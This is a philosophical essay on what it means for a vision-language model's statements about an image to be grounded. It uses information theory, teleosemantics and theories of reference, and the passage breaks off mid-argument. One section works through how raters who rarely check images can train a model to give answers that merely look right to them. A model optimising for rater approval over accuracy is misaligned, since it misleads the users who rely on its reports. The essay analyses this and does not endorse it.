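Dretske combined the two ideas in his account of knowledge. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce their arrival with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. The pattern carries the information that the friend is at the door. A listener who would have believed this on hearing any knock doesn't know that it is the friend, even though the knocking caused the belief. Dretske required that the features of the signal that carry the information, in this case the pattern, also cause the belief. He added that the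 believer need not be reliable in general. A gullible person who believes every story about elephants can still know there are elephants in the garden by seeing them. By the same reasoning, a model that often invents things could give a well-grounded answer about this particular banana.

Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville (2017), in *Signals that make a Difference*, criticised Skyrms's measure for a related reason. They argued that it captures the information a signal carries but not how information flows through a network, which only a causal measure can capture. For the banana, we could toss a coin to choose a colour, edit the photograph to match and calculate the mutual information between the chosen colour and the answer. The colour now has an entropy of 1 bit. If Model B is still right 85% of the time, its answers carry 0.39 bits about the colour. The answers of a model that copies an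 old caption or infers the colour from the fruit's shape carry none, because neither the caption nor the shape changes with the coin. This measure is as much causal as informational, and it requires editing the images.

### Which images count

The amount of information in an answer depends on which images we include, because the probabilities are calculated over that population. Model B's answers carry 0.39 bits when half of the bananas are yellow, 0.15 bits when 90% are, about 0.02 bits when 99% are, and none when all are. The model processes each photograph the same way in every case.

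The choice of image collection can also change whether a model that guesses counts as grounded. If a model infers a fruit's colour from its shape, its answers carry one bit of information about colour on a collection with equal numbers of yellow bananas and red strawberries, but none on a collection of yellow and green bananas.

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example. Cameras and image-processing software leave invisible traces in the pixels, and some traces are more common with certain kinds of subject. Image encoders learn to rely on these traces. When the researchers strengthened the link between trace and subject in training, the models' performance fell further once the link changed. The traces carried information about the subject in one population of images but not in another.

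Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Scarantino discusses Ruth Millikan's example of bacteria that use tiny internal magnets to find water with little oxygen. Following the magnet north leads down to such water in the northern hemisphere, but up and away from it in the southern hemisphere. Whether a particular bacterium's magnet carries information about oxygen therefore depends on which other bacteria we group it with. Millikan suggested using the samples that the animal or its species has encountered. Scarantino prefers to say that information is always relative to background data and is objective once we specify the data.

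Scarantino's answer seems right, but it leaves open which images we should use for a vision-language model. We could use those in its training data, those in a test set, or those its users will send. A model that relies on chest tubes to diagnose a pneumothorax may do well by the first two standards and badly by the third. The third is the one that matters to someone who has to rely on the model, and it is usually the hardest to estimate.

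If green bananas happen to appear only in dark photographs in a small test set, the responses of a model that detects brightness will correlate with colour in that set. Dretske would not call this correlation information, because he required a lawful connection. Scarantino would, while warning that we can't expect an accidental correlation to continue.

### What a single answer carries

Mutual information is an average, so it is a property of a model and a population of images, not of any single answer. Dretske made this objection to using Shannon's theory as a theory of content. We can average the amounts of information in two messages, but we can't average their contents, such as the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married. Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, argues that Shannon's theory already contains an adequate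 account of content, contrary to the usual view that it covers only quantity.

There is a corresponding measure for one signal, which Scarantino calls singular mutual information:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{colour} \mid \text{answer})}{P(\text{colour})}.$$

When Model B correctly answers "green", the score is $\log_2(0.386/0.1)$, or 1.95 bits. A correct "yellow" scores only 0.12, because yellow was likely anyway. Calling a yellow banana green scores −0.55, and calling a green banana yellow scores −2.38. Weighting these four scores by the shares in the table gives the average of 0.15 bits.

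These scores still depend on the whole population, and they can't distinguish between two answers of the same type. If Model B reads the colour of one yellow banana and makes a lucky guess about the next, both answers score 0.12. It is also unclear what "more certain" means for a single statement. Model B's "green" makes the true colour of a green banana almost four times as probable, but it raises the user's uncertainty from 0.47 to 0.96 bits because both colours are now plausible.

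Researchers who need a score for one output often use the model's own probabilities. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRL*, trained a model to describe an image before reasoning about it, and scored each description by comparing the entropy of each token with and without the image:

$$H(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}) - H(y_t \mid \text{image}, q, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is a token of the description and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. A description's score is the average over its tokens. On six benchmarks, the researchers sorted descriptions into groups by score and found that higher-scoring groups led to more correct answers, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.94. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, accuracy rose from about 32% in the lowest group to 80% in the highest. The researchers excluded questions that the model could answer without the image, so easy guesses do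 not explain the result.

The score measures how much the image reduces the model's uncertainty about its next word, not how much a user can learn about the image from that word. A model that becomes confident of the wrong colour when it sees the image will score well. The score can also be negative when the image has a clear effect. In the earlier example, the model gave "yellow" a probability of 0.95 without the image and 0.73 with the image of a green banana. The image made the model less certain of its answer, so its entropy rose and the score is about −0.56 bits. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities with the image differ from those without it. This is never negative, and for the green banana it is about 0.39 bits. It detects the image's effect even though the model's most likely answer is still wrong.

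### Why information leaves no room for mistakes

Suppose Model B answers "yellow" for a green banana. According to Dretske, the answer does not carry the information that the banana is yellow, because information must be true. He wrote that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. The answer still rules out colours that never lead Model B to answer "yellow", so it may carry the information that the banana is either yellow or green, which is true.

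The weaker accounts have the same difficulty. Scarantino points out that an eagle call can correctly indicate that an eagle is more probable than before, even if no eagle is there. Model B's mistaken "yellow" likewise raises the probability of a yellow banana from 0.90 to 0.98, which is correct for this population. The statement is false, but we can't find anything false in the information it carries.

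The word "yellow" has its meaning in English, so the statement is false whatever information it carries. But this doesn't settle what the internal states that lead to the statement stand for. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that occurs when the model sees a yellow banana, and also when it sees a green one in warm evening light. We would like to say that the pattern stands for yellow and is mistaken in the second case. But it fits the condition "yellow, or green in evening light" equally well. If the pattern stands for whatever it reliably occurs with, it stands for that condition and is never mistaken.

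Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem in the 1980s, because the unwanted content joins two conditions with "or". The usual example is a thought that dogs cause but that a fox in poor light can also cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes several attempts to explain why the thought is about dogs rather than dogs or foxes. One is to count only what causes the thought under normal conditions, such as good light. But then it isn't clear why the thought means "dog" and not "dog in good light", or why it keeps its meaning after dark. Fodor proposed that foxes cause the thought only because dogs do, and not the other way round. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

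More elaborate uses of probability do not seem to be enough. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined eight theories that determine a belief's content only from its causes and their probabilities, together with 240 combinations of them. They tested whether each theory allows a belief to be about dogs rather than about dogs or foxes, and whether it allows the belief to be about the dog rather than the pattern of light the dog produces on the retina. Some theories passed the first test and some passed the second, but none passed both.

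The banana example shows why the tasks conflict. If we take the answer to be about the condition it makes most probable, we can never favour "green" over "yellow or green", which is always at least as probable. If we instead choose the condition whose probability the answer multiplies by the largest factor, Model B's "green" is correctly matched to "green", with a factor of 3.9, over "yellow or green", with a factor of 1. But the banana's colour affects the answer only through the pixels and the encoder's activations, and the answer is at least as closely tied to those nearer causes as to the banana. The second rule will therefore tend to make the answer about the pixels.

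Some accounts define a signal's content as something other than the information it actually carries. *Propositional content in signalling systems* modifies Skyrms's view so that a signal's content is the information it would carry if the system evolved to a nearby stable point where each state of the world has its own signal. A signal can then be false when it doesn't actually carry that information. Dretske's own solution was that an internal state means what it has the function of carrying information about, even when it fails to do so.

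## Is a statement grounded if the model represents what the image shows?

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we can say it has failed. Dretske's solution treats internal states the same way. If a pattern of activations has the function of carrying information about yellow bananas but occurs in response to a green one, it is mistaken. Philosophers call theories that explain meaning through function "teleosemantic". The notion of representational grounding is based on these theories, and it allows a statement to be grounded and still be false.

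### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing along a street and sees it as a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to distinguish a mental state's target, here the paper, from its content, "cat". The person is mistaken because the content doesn't match the target. To allow for such mistakes, a theory of representation has to explain why the content is "cat" and not "cat or crumpled paper", which is an instance of the disjunction problem.

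Most teleosemantic theories rely on a historical account of function. A trait's function is whatever earlier traits of the same kind did that explains why the trait still exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is a function. This account gives a standard of success that nobody had to set, and it allows a trait to have a function it rarely performs. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise an ovum even though very few do.

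Learning can take the place of natural selection in giving a system its functions. Shea counts an outcome as a function of a system if the system produces it robustly and if natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the organism's own survival has stabilised it. Misrepresentation then helps to explain why the system's behaviour fails, but it is not the same as failure. An animal can represent a branch correctly and still miss it because its leg slips, or misjudge the branch and land on it by luck. Learning can even favour states that are often wrong, when a false alarm does little harm and a missed danger does a lot. A model trained to flag every doubtful X-ray might therefore represent a disease as present far more often than it is, while working as it was trained to.

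### What the frog's fly detector represents

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, because such things produce a particular state in its visual system. They are usually flies or other food in the wild, but may be pellets in a laboratory. Whether the frog is mistaken about a pellet depends on what the state represents, and philosophers have disagreed about this for decades.

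Ruth Millikan, who set out a short version of her theory in 1989, looks at the frog's prey-catching system, which uses the state. For this system to have helped frogs survive in the past, there had to be food where they snapped. On her account, the state therefore represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food.

In a 2017 book, Karen Neander defended a rival theory that focuses on the part that produces the state. Natural selection can only have favoured responses that the visual system was able to make, and the system cannot respond to an object's nutritional value. According to Neander, the state therefore represents something small, dark and moving. On this view, the frog is right about the pellet, even though the pellet is not food. Mistakes are still possible, since a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch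 an experimenter's hand.

Jerry Fodor concluded that there was no fact of the matter about whether the frog's detector had the function of detecting flies or small, dark, moving things. If all the small, dark, moving things in the pond were flies, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other, and we can describe the function either way. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, so it can separate two features that always occur together, as it separates the heart's pumping from its thumping. But this does not settle the frog's case, because both features were among the causes. The frog got food by detecting small, dark, moving things. Nicholas Agar combined the two contents into "small, dark, moving food".

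Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to challenge Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that occurs in response to red. The mutants enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because there are no snorf on the hill. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means something like "fewer snorf this way", even in a kimu that has never met a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. On Neander's theory, the state represents red.

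The same disagreement arises for the X-ray model that relies on chest tubes. Suppose training rewarded the answer "pneumothorax" whenever the patient had one, and the model developed a state that responds to tubes and leads to this answer. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the trapped air, because the answer succeeded only when there was air. It misrepresents a patient whose lung has recovered but whose tube is still in place. On Neander's theory, the state correctly represents a tube, and nothing in the model represents the air. The statement "pneumothorax" is therefore grounded according to Millikan's theory but not according to Neander's.

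Neander's verdict seems better for this purpose. If a model cannot respond to air in an X-ray, none of its states can be wrong about the air in any useful sense, though someone else could use one to make a bad guess. Shea adds to Millikan's theory the requirement that, during selection, the state carried information about what it represents. This does not exclude the tube detector, because tubes and trapped air occurred together in the training data.

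### Two conditions for a language model

In their published paper of 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this kind of theory to language models. They argue that an internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

1. The state stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information.

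The first is easy to meet. People write about the world, so text carries information about it, and a model that learns from text has an indirect causal link to what the text describes. Most people have the same kind of link to enriched uranium, which they have only heard or read about.

The second condition is harder to establish, because a language model's immediate task is to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In one common method, people compare pairs of responses, and training makes the preferred response more probable. In a 2025 draft, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank responses only by how truthful they are. They argue that internal states that help produce true answers would then persist because they carry information about the world, and would so acquire the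 function of carrying it. They argue more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board is the best way to predict the next move.

Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a fairly minor procedure, and that it would be odd if it made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and performance are separate matters, since some very simple animals have internal states with content, and a system could produce impressive text without any such states.

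The two conditions explain why Coelho Mollo and Millière consider image input neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. It is not necessary because the causal contact can be indirect, as *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) notes in restating the account. In the 2025 draft, they use CLIP to show that it is not sufficient. They see no clear pressure in CLIP's training for states that track the world beyond what matching pictures with captions requires. In a 2026 summary, they say more generally that without the right learning history, a model that receives pixels will represent only patterns in the pixels.

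These claims are about whether a model's states can concern bananas and colours in general. A statement about a particular photograph requires image input, because a model can't learn the colour of this banana by reading. The claim about sufficiency also applies to such statements, though the CLIP example seems weaker than Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest. To match one photograph with "a green banana" and another with "a yellow banana", a model has to track colour, so the matching task can itself select for states that track it. The same holds for the learned mapping that connects an image encoder to a language model. Even if the language model's parameters stay fixed, training keeps the versions of the mapping that lead to better captions or answers.

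In their summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. Developers train these on images, language, the robot's bodily states and records of its movements. An earlier system, SayCan, used an already trained language model to break instructions into steps for a robot, and the robot's successes and failures never changed the language model. In the newer models, training keeps some visual states because they help the robot act successfully. A state that helps a gripper close on a banana has a function tied to the banana itself, not just to descriptions of it. This does not show that the same state produces the model's sentences about the banana.

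The summary ends with the possibility that models have internal states whose content matches no human concept. Models are trained very differently from how people evolve and grow up, and their training may favour ways of dividing up the world that suit prediction or reward. A model might have no state that represents yellow, only one that represents some range of colours, lighting and fruit for which we have no word. It would then be hard to say whether the model was wrong about the banana's colour, because its state would not be about colour in our sense.

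### Was the model wrong about the green banana?

When a model calls a green banana yellow, the sentence is false, but the model's internal states may still be accurate. If the error is instead in the encoder, the green banana produces the state that normally occurs for yellow fruit, and that state leads the model to answer "yellow". If training gave this state the function of representing the fruit's colour, the model has misrepresented the banana, and its answer is a grounded mistake, like that of a person who misjudges a colour in poor light.

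In other cases the model may represent the colour correctly and say something else. In the earlier example, the image of the green banana contributed −2, which correctly counted in favour of green. But the total score was still 1 in favour of "yellow", so the model answered "yellow".

It is less clear what the total of 1 represents. If training shaped it to identify the colour of the fruit in the photograph, then it also represents that colour, but incorrectly, and the model has one correct and one mistaken state about the same banana. If training shaped it only to produce a likely sentence, it does not represent this banana at all. Whether the model misrepresented the colour therefore depends on which state we mean.

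The model may also have no internal state that represents the colour of this banana. In that case, it recognises the fruit and answers from what it has learned about bananas in general, which is that they are usually yellow. That generalisation is correct, and no state in the model misrepresents the photograph, but the model's statement about the photograph is false. The answer is ungrounded in the representational sense, and it would still be ungrounded if the banana were yellow.

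A mirage, in which a model describes a photograph that nobody supplied, presents a different problem. A state whose function is to stand for what an image shows might occur when there is no image, as a frog's detector might fire in an empty tank. The model's description could then come from a state with the right function. If we do not want to call this description grounded, we also have to require that the state is responding to an image on this occasion.

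### Accuracy, or what looks accurate to the rater

The argument from fine-tuning depends on what the raters reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière's imagined judges care only about truth, and the example leaves open how they find out what is true. Suppose the raters of answers about bananas look at the photograph with probability $v$. If they look, they approve the correct colour. If they do not, they approve "yellow" because it sounds right, and reject "green". With 90% yellow bananas, a model that reads the colour and a model that always answers "yellow" will receive approval at the following rates:

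$$R_{\text{read}} = 0.9 + 0.1v, \qquad R_{\text{guess}} = 0.9 + 0.1(1 - v).$$

If the raters look at 80% of the photographs, they approve 98% of answers from a model that reads the colour and 92% from one that guesses, so training favours states that track the colour. If they look at only 40%, they approve 94% of answers from reading and 96% from guessing, so training favours guessing, even though the model that reads the colour is always right. In this simplified case, reading gets more approval than guessing only if the raters look at more than half of the photographs.

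An automatic rater that compares answers with stored labels checks every answer the same way, but training with it can select only for agreement with those labels. If the people who wrote the labels had not looked carefully at the images, the model would learn to reproduce their guesses.

Even if training always selects for approval, it doesn't follow that a model's states can only be about what raters like. Neander gives the example of a gene that might persist in antelopes because it changes the shape of their haemoglobin, which increases their oxygen uptake, which lets them graze on higher ground, which improves their nutrition. Each of these effects is a function of the gene. A model's colour state might likewise lead to a correct answer, then to approval, and then to the survival of the parameters behind it, and producing correct answers would still be one of the state's functions.

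Approval also doesn't have to be part of the content. Shea explains how Millikan deals with a similar problem about honeybee dances, which direct other bees to nectar. Every dance serves the survival of the hive, but a particular dance corresponds to nectar in a particular place, say 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. The content comes from what is specific to each dance. In the same way, approval is common to all rewarded answers, so it cannot distinguish the state for yellow from the state for green.

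However, this reasoning does not exclude "looks yellow to the rater", which is just as specific as "is yellow". A green banana can look yellow in a photograph taken in warm evening light. A rater who sees only the photograph will approve "yellow", and training will strengthen the state that led to that answer. The state is correct if its function is to track how the fruit looks to raters, but mistaken if its function is to track the fruit's real colour. Labels from someone who had held the banana could distinguish these functions, because training would then penalise "yellow". Without such examples, the history of selection may not determine which content the state has, just as Fodor thought it did not for the frog.

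### Can meaning come from causes and training?

Cojocariu thinks the problem would remain even if raters were careful. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the world corrects the frog's states directly. A rater corrects a language model by comparing its output with the rater's own beliefs. The model receives a number, so training selects for text that satisfies people who are in contact with the world. In this sense, Cojocariu thinks the model's connection with the world is only borrowed.

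Cojocariu adds that a frog's detector stops firing when the fly disappears, while a text-trained model's states depend only on what people once wrote. To illustrate, he imagines settlers on Mars who bring a language model from Earth. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because there is no air to breathe there. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text.

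This part of the criticism has less force for a vision-language model. If we replace the yellow banana in a photograph with a green one, the encoder's activations change at once, much as the frog's detector responds to the fly. Cojocariu thinks grounding requires a series of personal encounters in which something matters to the organism, and he writes that adding a camera supplies sensory data without these encounters. But that requirement is about experience, and it goes well beyond the demand that the world control the state.

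His point about borrowed standards is harder to answer, though it may exclude too much. Cojocariu notes that a child learns "hot" from being burned. A child who calls a lime yellow isn't hurt, and probably improves because an adult corrects the mistake. If correction by other people can give the child's colour states a function, it is unclear why it could never do the same for a model shown the same lime.

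Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, rejects the whole approach. He argues that causal relations, however complicated, cannot explain meaning. A thermometer's reading correlates with the temperature, but the thermometer does not understand temperature, and Stegemann thinks a training history does not supply what is missing. Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree about understanding, since they claim only that a model's states have content, not that the model understands anything or has a mind. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, agrees with Stegemann but asks how the chemicals in our own brains acquire meaning, a question that anyone who thinks causes and history can never be enough also has to answer.

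The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Roderick Chisholm with an older argument that being about something cannot be a physical relation. A physical relation requires both of the things it relates to exist. If the sun shines on a garden, there must be a sun and a garden. But someone can hope to meet a unicorn although there are no unicorns. One reply is that we build the thought of a unicorn from thoughts of horses and horns, which do exist. A similar reply could be made for a model that describes a banana in a photograph that does not exist, if the model's states for bananas and colours acquired their functions from real photographs. Philosophers dispute how far such a construction can go.

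### The same answers with a different history

Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks just as Davidson did. But Swampman has no history of evolution or learning, so on a teleosemantic theory his internal states have no functions and his thoughts are not about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* mentions an informal survey of philosophers sympathetic to naturalistic theories of mind, which found that this result was the main thing keeping them from accepting teleosemantics.

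Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the corresponding result for models. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to equal those of a fully trained one. If we extend their case to a vision-language model, both models give the same answer to every question about every photograph, but on their view only the trained one represents anything. Probing and patching would also give the same results for both, since their activations are identical.

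Some philosophers try to soften this conclusion. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argues that Swampman's states can come to have content, but still requires content to depend on structures that persist for a reason connected with their function. Shea restricts the result to simple systems and leaves open whether a duplicate human would have thoughts from the start. He adds that a duplicate would quickly acquire functions once it began to learn. A duplicate model with fixed parameters would not learn in this way, however many photographs it processed. But Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give its states functions.

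Shea also gives a reason to keep history in the account. A complicated system could be adjusted to produce many different outcomes reliably, and nothing about its present state makes one of them a success and another a failure. If the accidental model answers "yellow" for a green banana, we could say that it failed to report the colour in the photograph or that it succeeded in reporting the usual colour of bananas. If a trained model gives the same answer, its training can make one of these descriptions right.

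We don't expect to find a model that came about by accident, but less extreme cases matter in practice. Suppose one company rewards a model for naming the real colour of fruit, and another rewards a model for naming the colour that raters see. If the training photographs never include a green banana in evening light, the two procedures could produce the same parameters, and both models would call such a banana yellow. If the difference in rewards is enough to give the models' states different functions, the first model has misrepresented the banana and the second has not. Because their parameters are the same, we could tell which model was which only by looking at how the companies trained them.

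## What do a model's words refer to when it describes an image?

In the sentence "That banana is yellow", "yellow" ascribes a property, and "that banana" picks out the thing said to have it. A model can go wrong about either. Suppose a photograph shows a green banana beside a yellow lemon, and the model calls the banana yellow because it has attached the lemon's colour to the wrong fruit. The image caused the answer, and the model may have represented yellow correctly. The model would produce the same sentence if its prior that bananas are yellow overrode the image. To tell the two errors apart, we could turn the lemon red. A model that took the colour from the lemon would then call the banana red, while one that relied on its prior would still call it yellow.

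### Descriptions and histories

On a traditional view, a word or phrase refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it. This works well for phrases such as "the banana on the left". In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that names and many general words work differently. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example of Kripke's. A student, Luke, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it falsely states that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel proved this, so Luke's description fits Gödel. But when Luke repeats the claim, he is still talking about Peano, and what he says is false. On Kripke's account, Luke refers to Peano because someone once gave Peano that name, other people passed it on, and Luke's use belongs to that chain.

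Putnam made similar points about words for kinds of things. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false. Their word "beech" still refers to beeches because they defer to people who know the difference.

A picture can resemble something without representing it. Putnam imagined an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill as it crawls across the sand. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* explains, few people would say that the ant has represented Churchill, and Putnam held that a word can refer to a thing only if the two are causally linked in the right way. Photographs also depend on a causal link to their subjects. A photograph of one banana may resemble another from the same bunch equally well, but it is a photograph of the first because that one was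 in front of the lens.

Anders Søgaard suggested that a system could ground its words by learning a mapping from a language model's vectors to a vision model's, since the two sets of vectors have a similar geometry. In *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, Eichholtz objects that structural resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Even a perfect mapping would connect "banana" with how bananas look in general, so it could not determine which banana a sentence was about.

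### Do a language model's words refer at all?

Mandelkern and Linzen use Kripke's account to defend language models against the common argument that they receive only strings of symbols, and that symbols alone can't determine what they refer to. They reply that the strings have histories. People used "Peano" to refer to Peano in the model's training texts, and Luke needed little more than such a text to refer to him. If a model is part of our linguistic community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models are part of that community.

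One reason for doubt is that Kripke required the person who learns a name to intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not use it to refer to the emperor. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no intentions but thinks that training can serve the purpose of Kripke's requirement, which is to keep later uses of a name continuous with earlier ones. Training does this by making models use words as the training texts do. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but argues that its outputs can still get their meaning from the intentions behind its design.

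Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that meaning requires intentions. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and in their view the speaker's intention settles which. Similarly, in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. They conclude that if a model has no intention that selects one reading, it has said nothing. Readers supply a meaning by treating the text as if a competent speaker had produced it.

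Part of their argument is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word means. This is true of the initial vector, but later layers change it in response to the surrounding tokens, so the vectors for "bat" in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket will differ. In a vision-language model, the image tokens can also contribute to this difference.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language with the grammar of English but quite different meanings. They argue that a model trained on its texts could end up with exactly the same parameters as one trained on English, so models are not sensitive to what words mean. This argument is much weaker for a model trained on captioned photographs. If "yellow" meant green in the other language, its speakers would write "yellow" under photographs of green bananas, and training would produce a different model. This shows that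 training can connect visible properties with the words for them, though not that the model has intentions.

I think there is a fairly good case that words such as "banana" and "yellow", and names, have inherited reference. But inherited reference cannot cover "that banana", which refers to a different banana in almost every conversation, so training text cannot settle in advance which one is meant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals*, words like "that" require a gesture or a special intention from the speaker to settle what they refer to.

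A model's words might instead get their reference from the user's words. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) considers a thinker who has no senses but communicates in language. If someone else sees a person and says "That person is hungry", the thinker can reply "OK, that person is hungry" and refer to the same person. Similarly, if a user looks at a banana and asks what colour it is, the model's "it" may refer to that banana through the user's question, even if the image never reaches the model.

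*Referring to the recently seen* (Kelleher and Dobnik, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of reference. An anaphoric reference picks up something already mentioned in the conversation, an exophoric reference picks out something the participants perceive but have not yet mentioned, and an evoking reference draws on background knowledge. A model's "the banana" is anaphoric when the user has just asked about the banana. If the user asks only "What is in this picture?", it has to be exophoric, and the model has to identify the object from the image. Open questions are therefore a better test of whether a model can use an image to refer to things.

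Another test is whether a model can refer to something by a new name. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses prompts that ask a model to invent a name, such as "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, or a name for part of a diagram. The training texts never used the new name for that object, so the model can't have inherited the reference from them. Lederman and Mahowald think the user's or the designers' intentions don't fully explain such cases, and they count success as some evidence that the model has intentions of its own. Koch notes that a text-only model can't introduce a name for an object by pointing it out. A model that receives a photograph of two bananas and names the left one "Bertie" comes much closer to doing so.

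### Pointing without looking

"Dthat", a paper by David Kaplan that Seltzer quotes, gives an example of a speaker who refers to one thing while expecting another. Without turning to look, Kaplan points at the place on his wall where a picture of Rudolf Carnap has long hung, and says that it is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. Unknown to him, someone has replaced it with a picture of Spiro Agnew, the American vice-president. Kaplan concludes that he has said something false about the picture of Agnew, although he meant to say something true about the picture of Carnap.

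A model that calls a green banana yellow is in a similar position. "The banana in this photograph" refers to the green banana because that is the one in the user's photograph, but "yellow" comes from what bananas are usually like. Attaching the photograph corresponds to Kaplan's gesture, and the model's prior corresponds to his memory of the wall. Reference therefore can't be what makes a statement grounded, since the model refers to the right banana but bases the colour it reports on its prior instead of the image.

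The comparison is not exact, because Kaplan had a particular picture in mind, while a model's prior concerns bananas in general. Kaplan later held that a speaker's intention can fix the reference even when the gesture is mistaken, so someone who concentrates on one dog but accidentally points at another may still refer to the first. In the model's case, there is usually no second banana that it could have meant. This makes it easier to say that the model is wrong about the green banana, rather than talking about something else.

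Kaplan had his back to the wall, whereas the model has processed the photograph, and the colour may even be present in its activations. The model is more like a speaker who faces the wall with open eyes and still describes the picture that used to be there.

### An information link and attention

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans asked what it takes to think of an object as "that one". He argued that the thinker must have an information link to the object, which means receiving information from it through perception. The information may be wrong, since a person can think about that banana while misjudging its colour. Evans held that the thinker must also know which object they are thinking about, and for an object in view this normally involves being able to work out where it is.

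A vision-language model can have an information link to a photographed banana, because light from the banana produced the pixels and the pixels determine the image tokens. It is less clear whether the model can locate the banana. It may be able to give the banana's position in the picture, but the picture often doesn't show where in the world the banana was.

John Campbell objected to the location requirement with a case in which a tilted mirror makes a tomato appear to be somewhere it is not, but the viewer can apparently still think about the tomato. Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, replies that Campbell misreads Evans, who did not require the information link itself to give the object's location directly. If Grush is right, a model may be able to refer to a photographed banana without knowing where the banana is.

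On Campbell's own account, as *3. Demonstration and Communication* summarises it, perceptual attention fixes what a demonstrative refers to by highlighting one object in experience. When a gardener looks at a slug in the salad and thinks "That's a fat slug", "that" refers to the slug because attention has highlighted it. When a second person arrives, the two of them look back and forth between the slug and each other until both are attending to it.

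Raftopoulos and Müller (2002), in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, accept that attention matters but object that Campbell connects concepts only with the content of experience, which is itself a representation. They look for a causal link to the object that doesn't depend on describing it. Their main evidence is that people can keep track of several identical shapes moving among other identical shapes. People can't tell these shapes apart by colour or form, so the visual system must pick out each one by its path through space and time. They call this individuating an object, as opposed to identifying it as a banana or a house, and think individuation alone can fix what "that" refers to.

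Vision-language models also have a mechanism called attention. As the model processes a token, it computes a score $s_j$ for how relevant each available token $j$ is, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

It then adds up the vectors from those tokens, each multiplied by its token's weight. If only two image tokens mattered, one from the left banana with a score of 3 and one from the right banana with a score of 1, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12, so most of the information would come from the left banana.

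A model's attention resembles Campbell's in that it selects some information for use, but it selects among tokens rather than objects, and a banana may cover fifty tokens or share one with the table. A model also has many attention components in every layer, and they may give most weight to different places at once, so the model as a whole may not attend to any single thing. Campbell's attention is also part of conscious experience, which the formula for a model's attention doesn't require.

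High attention weights can also mislead because the encoder mixes information from different parts of the picture before the language model receives the image tokens. A token from the banana's position may carry the lemon's colour, so a model could give that token nearly all the weight and still report the wrong colour. Reference depends on whether information from one object controls the answer, and patching can test this better than a map of attention weights. If we swap the activations that carry the two bananas' colours, a model answering about the banana on the left should give the colour of the one on the right.

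### When there is no image

Suppose a model writes "The nodule in the left lung is 8 mm wide" when nobody has given it a scan. We could call the sentence false, or we could say that "the nodule in the left lung" refers to nothing, so the sentence is neither true nor false.

Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions supports the first answer. Let $N(x)$ mean that $x$ is a nodule in the left lung, and $W(x)$ that $x$ is 8 mm wide. According to Russell, the sentence claims that there is exactly one such nodule and that it is 8 mm wide:

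$$\exists x\,\bigl(N(x) \land \forall y\,(N(y) \rightarrow y = x) \land W(x)\bigr)$$

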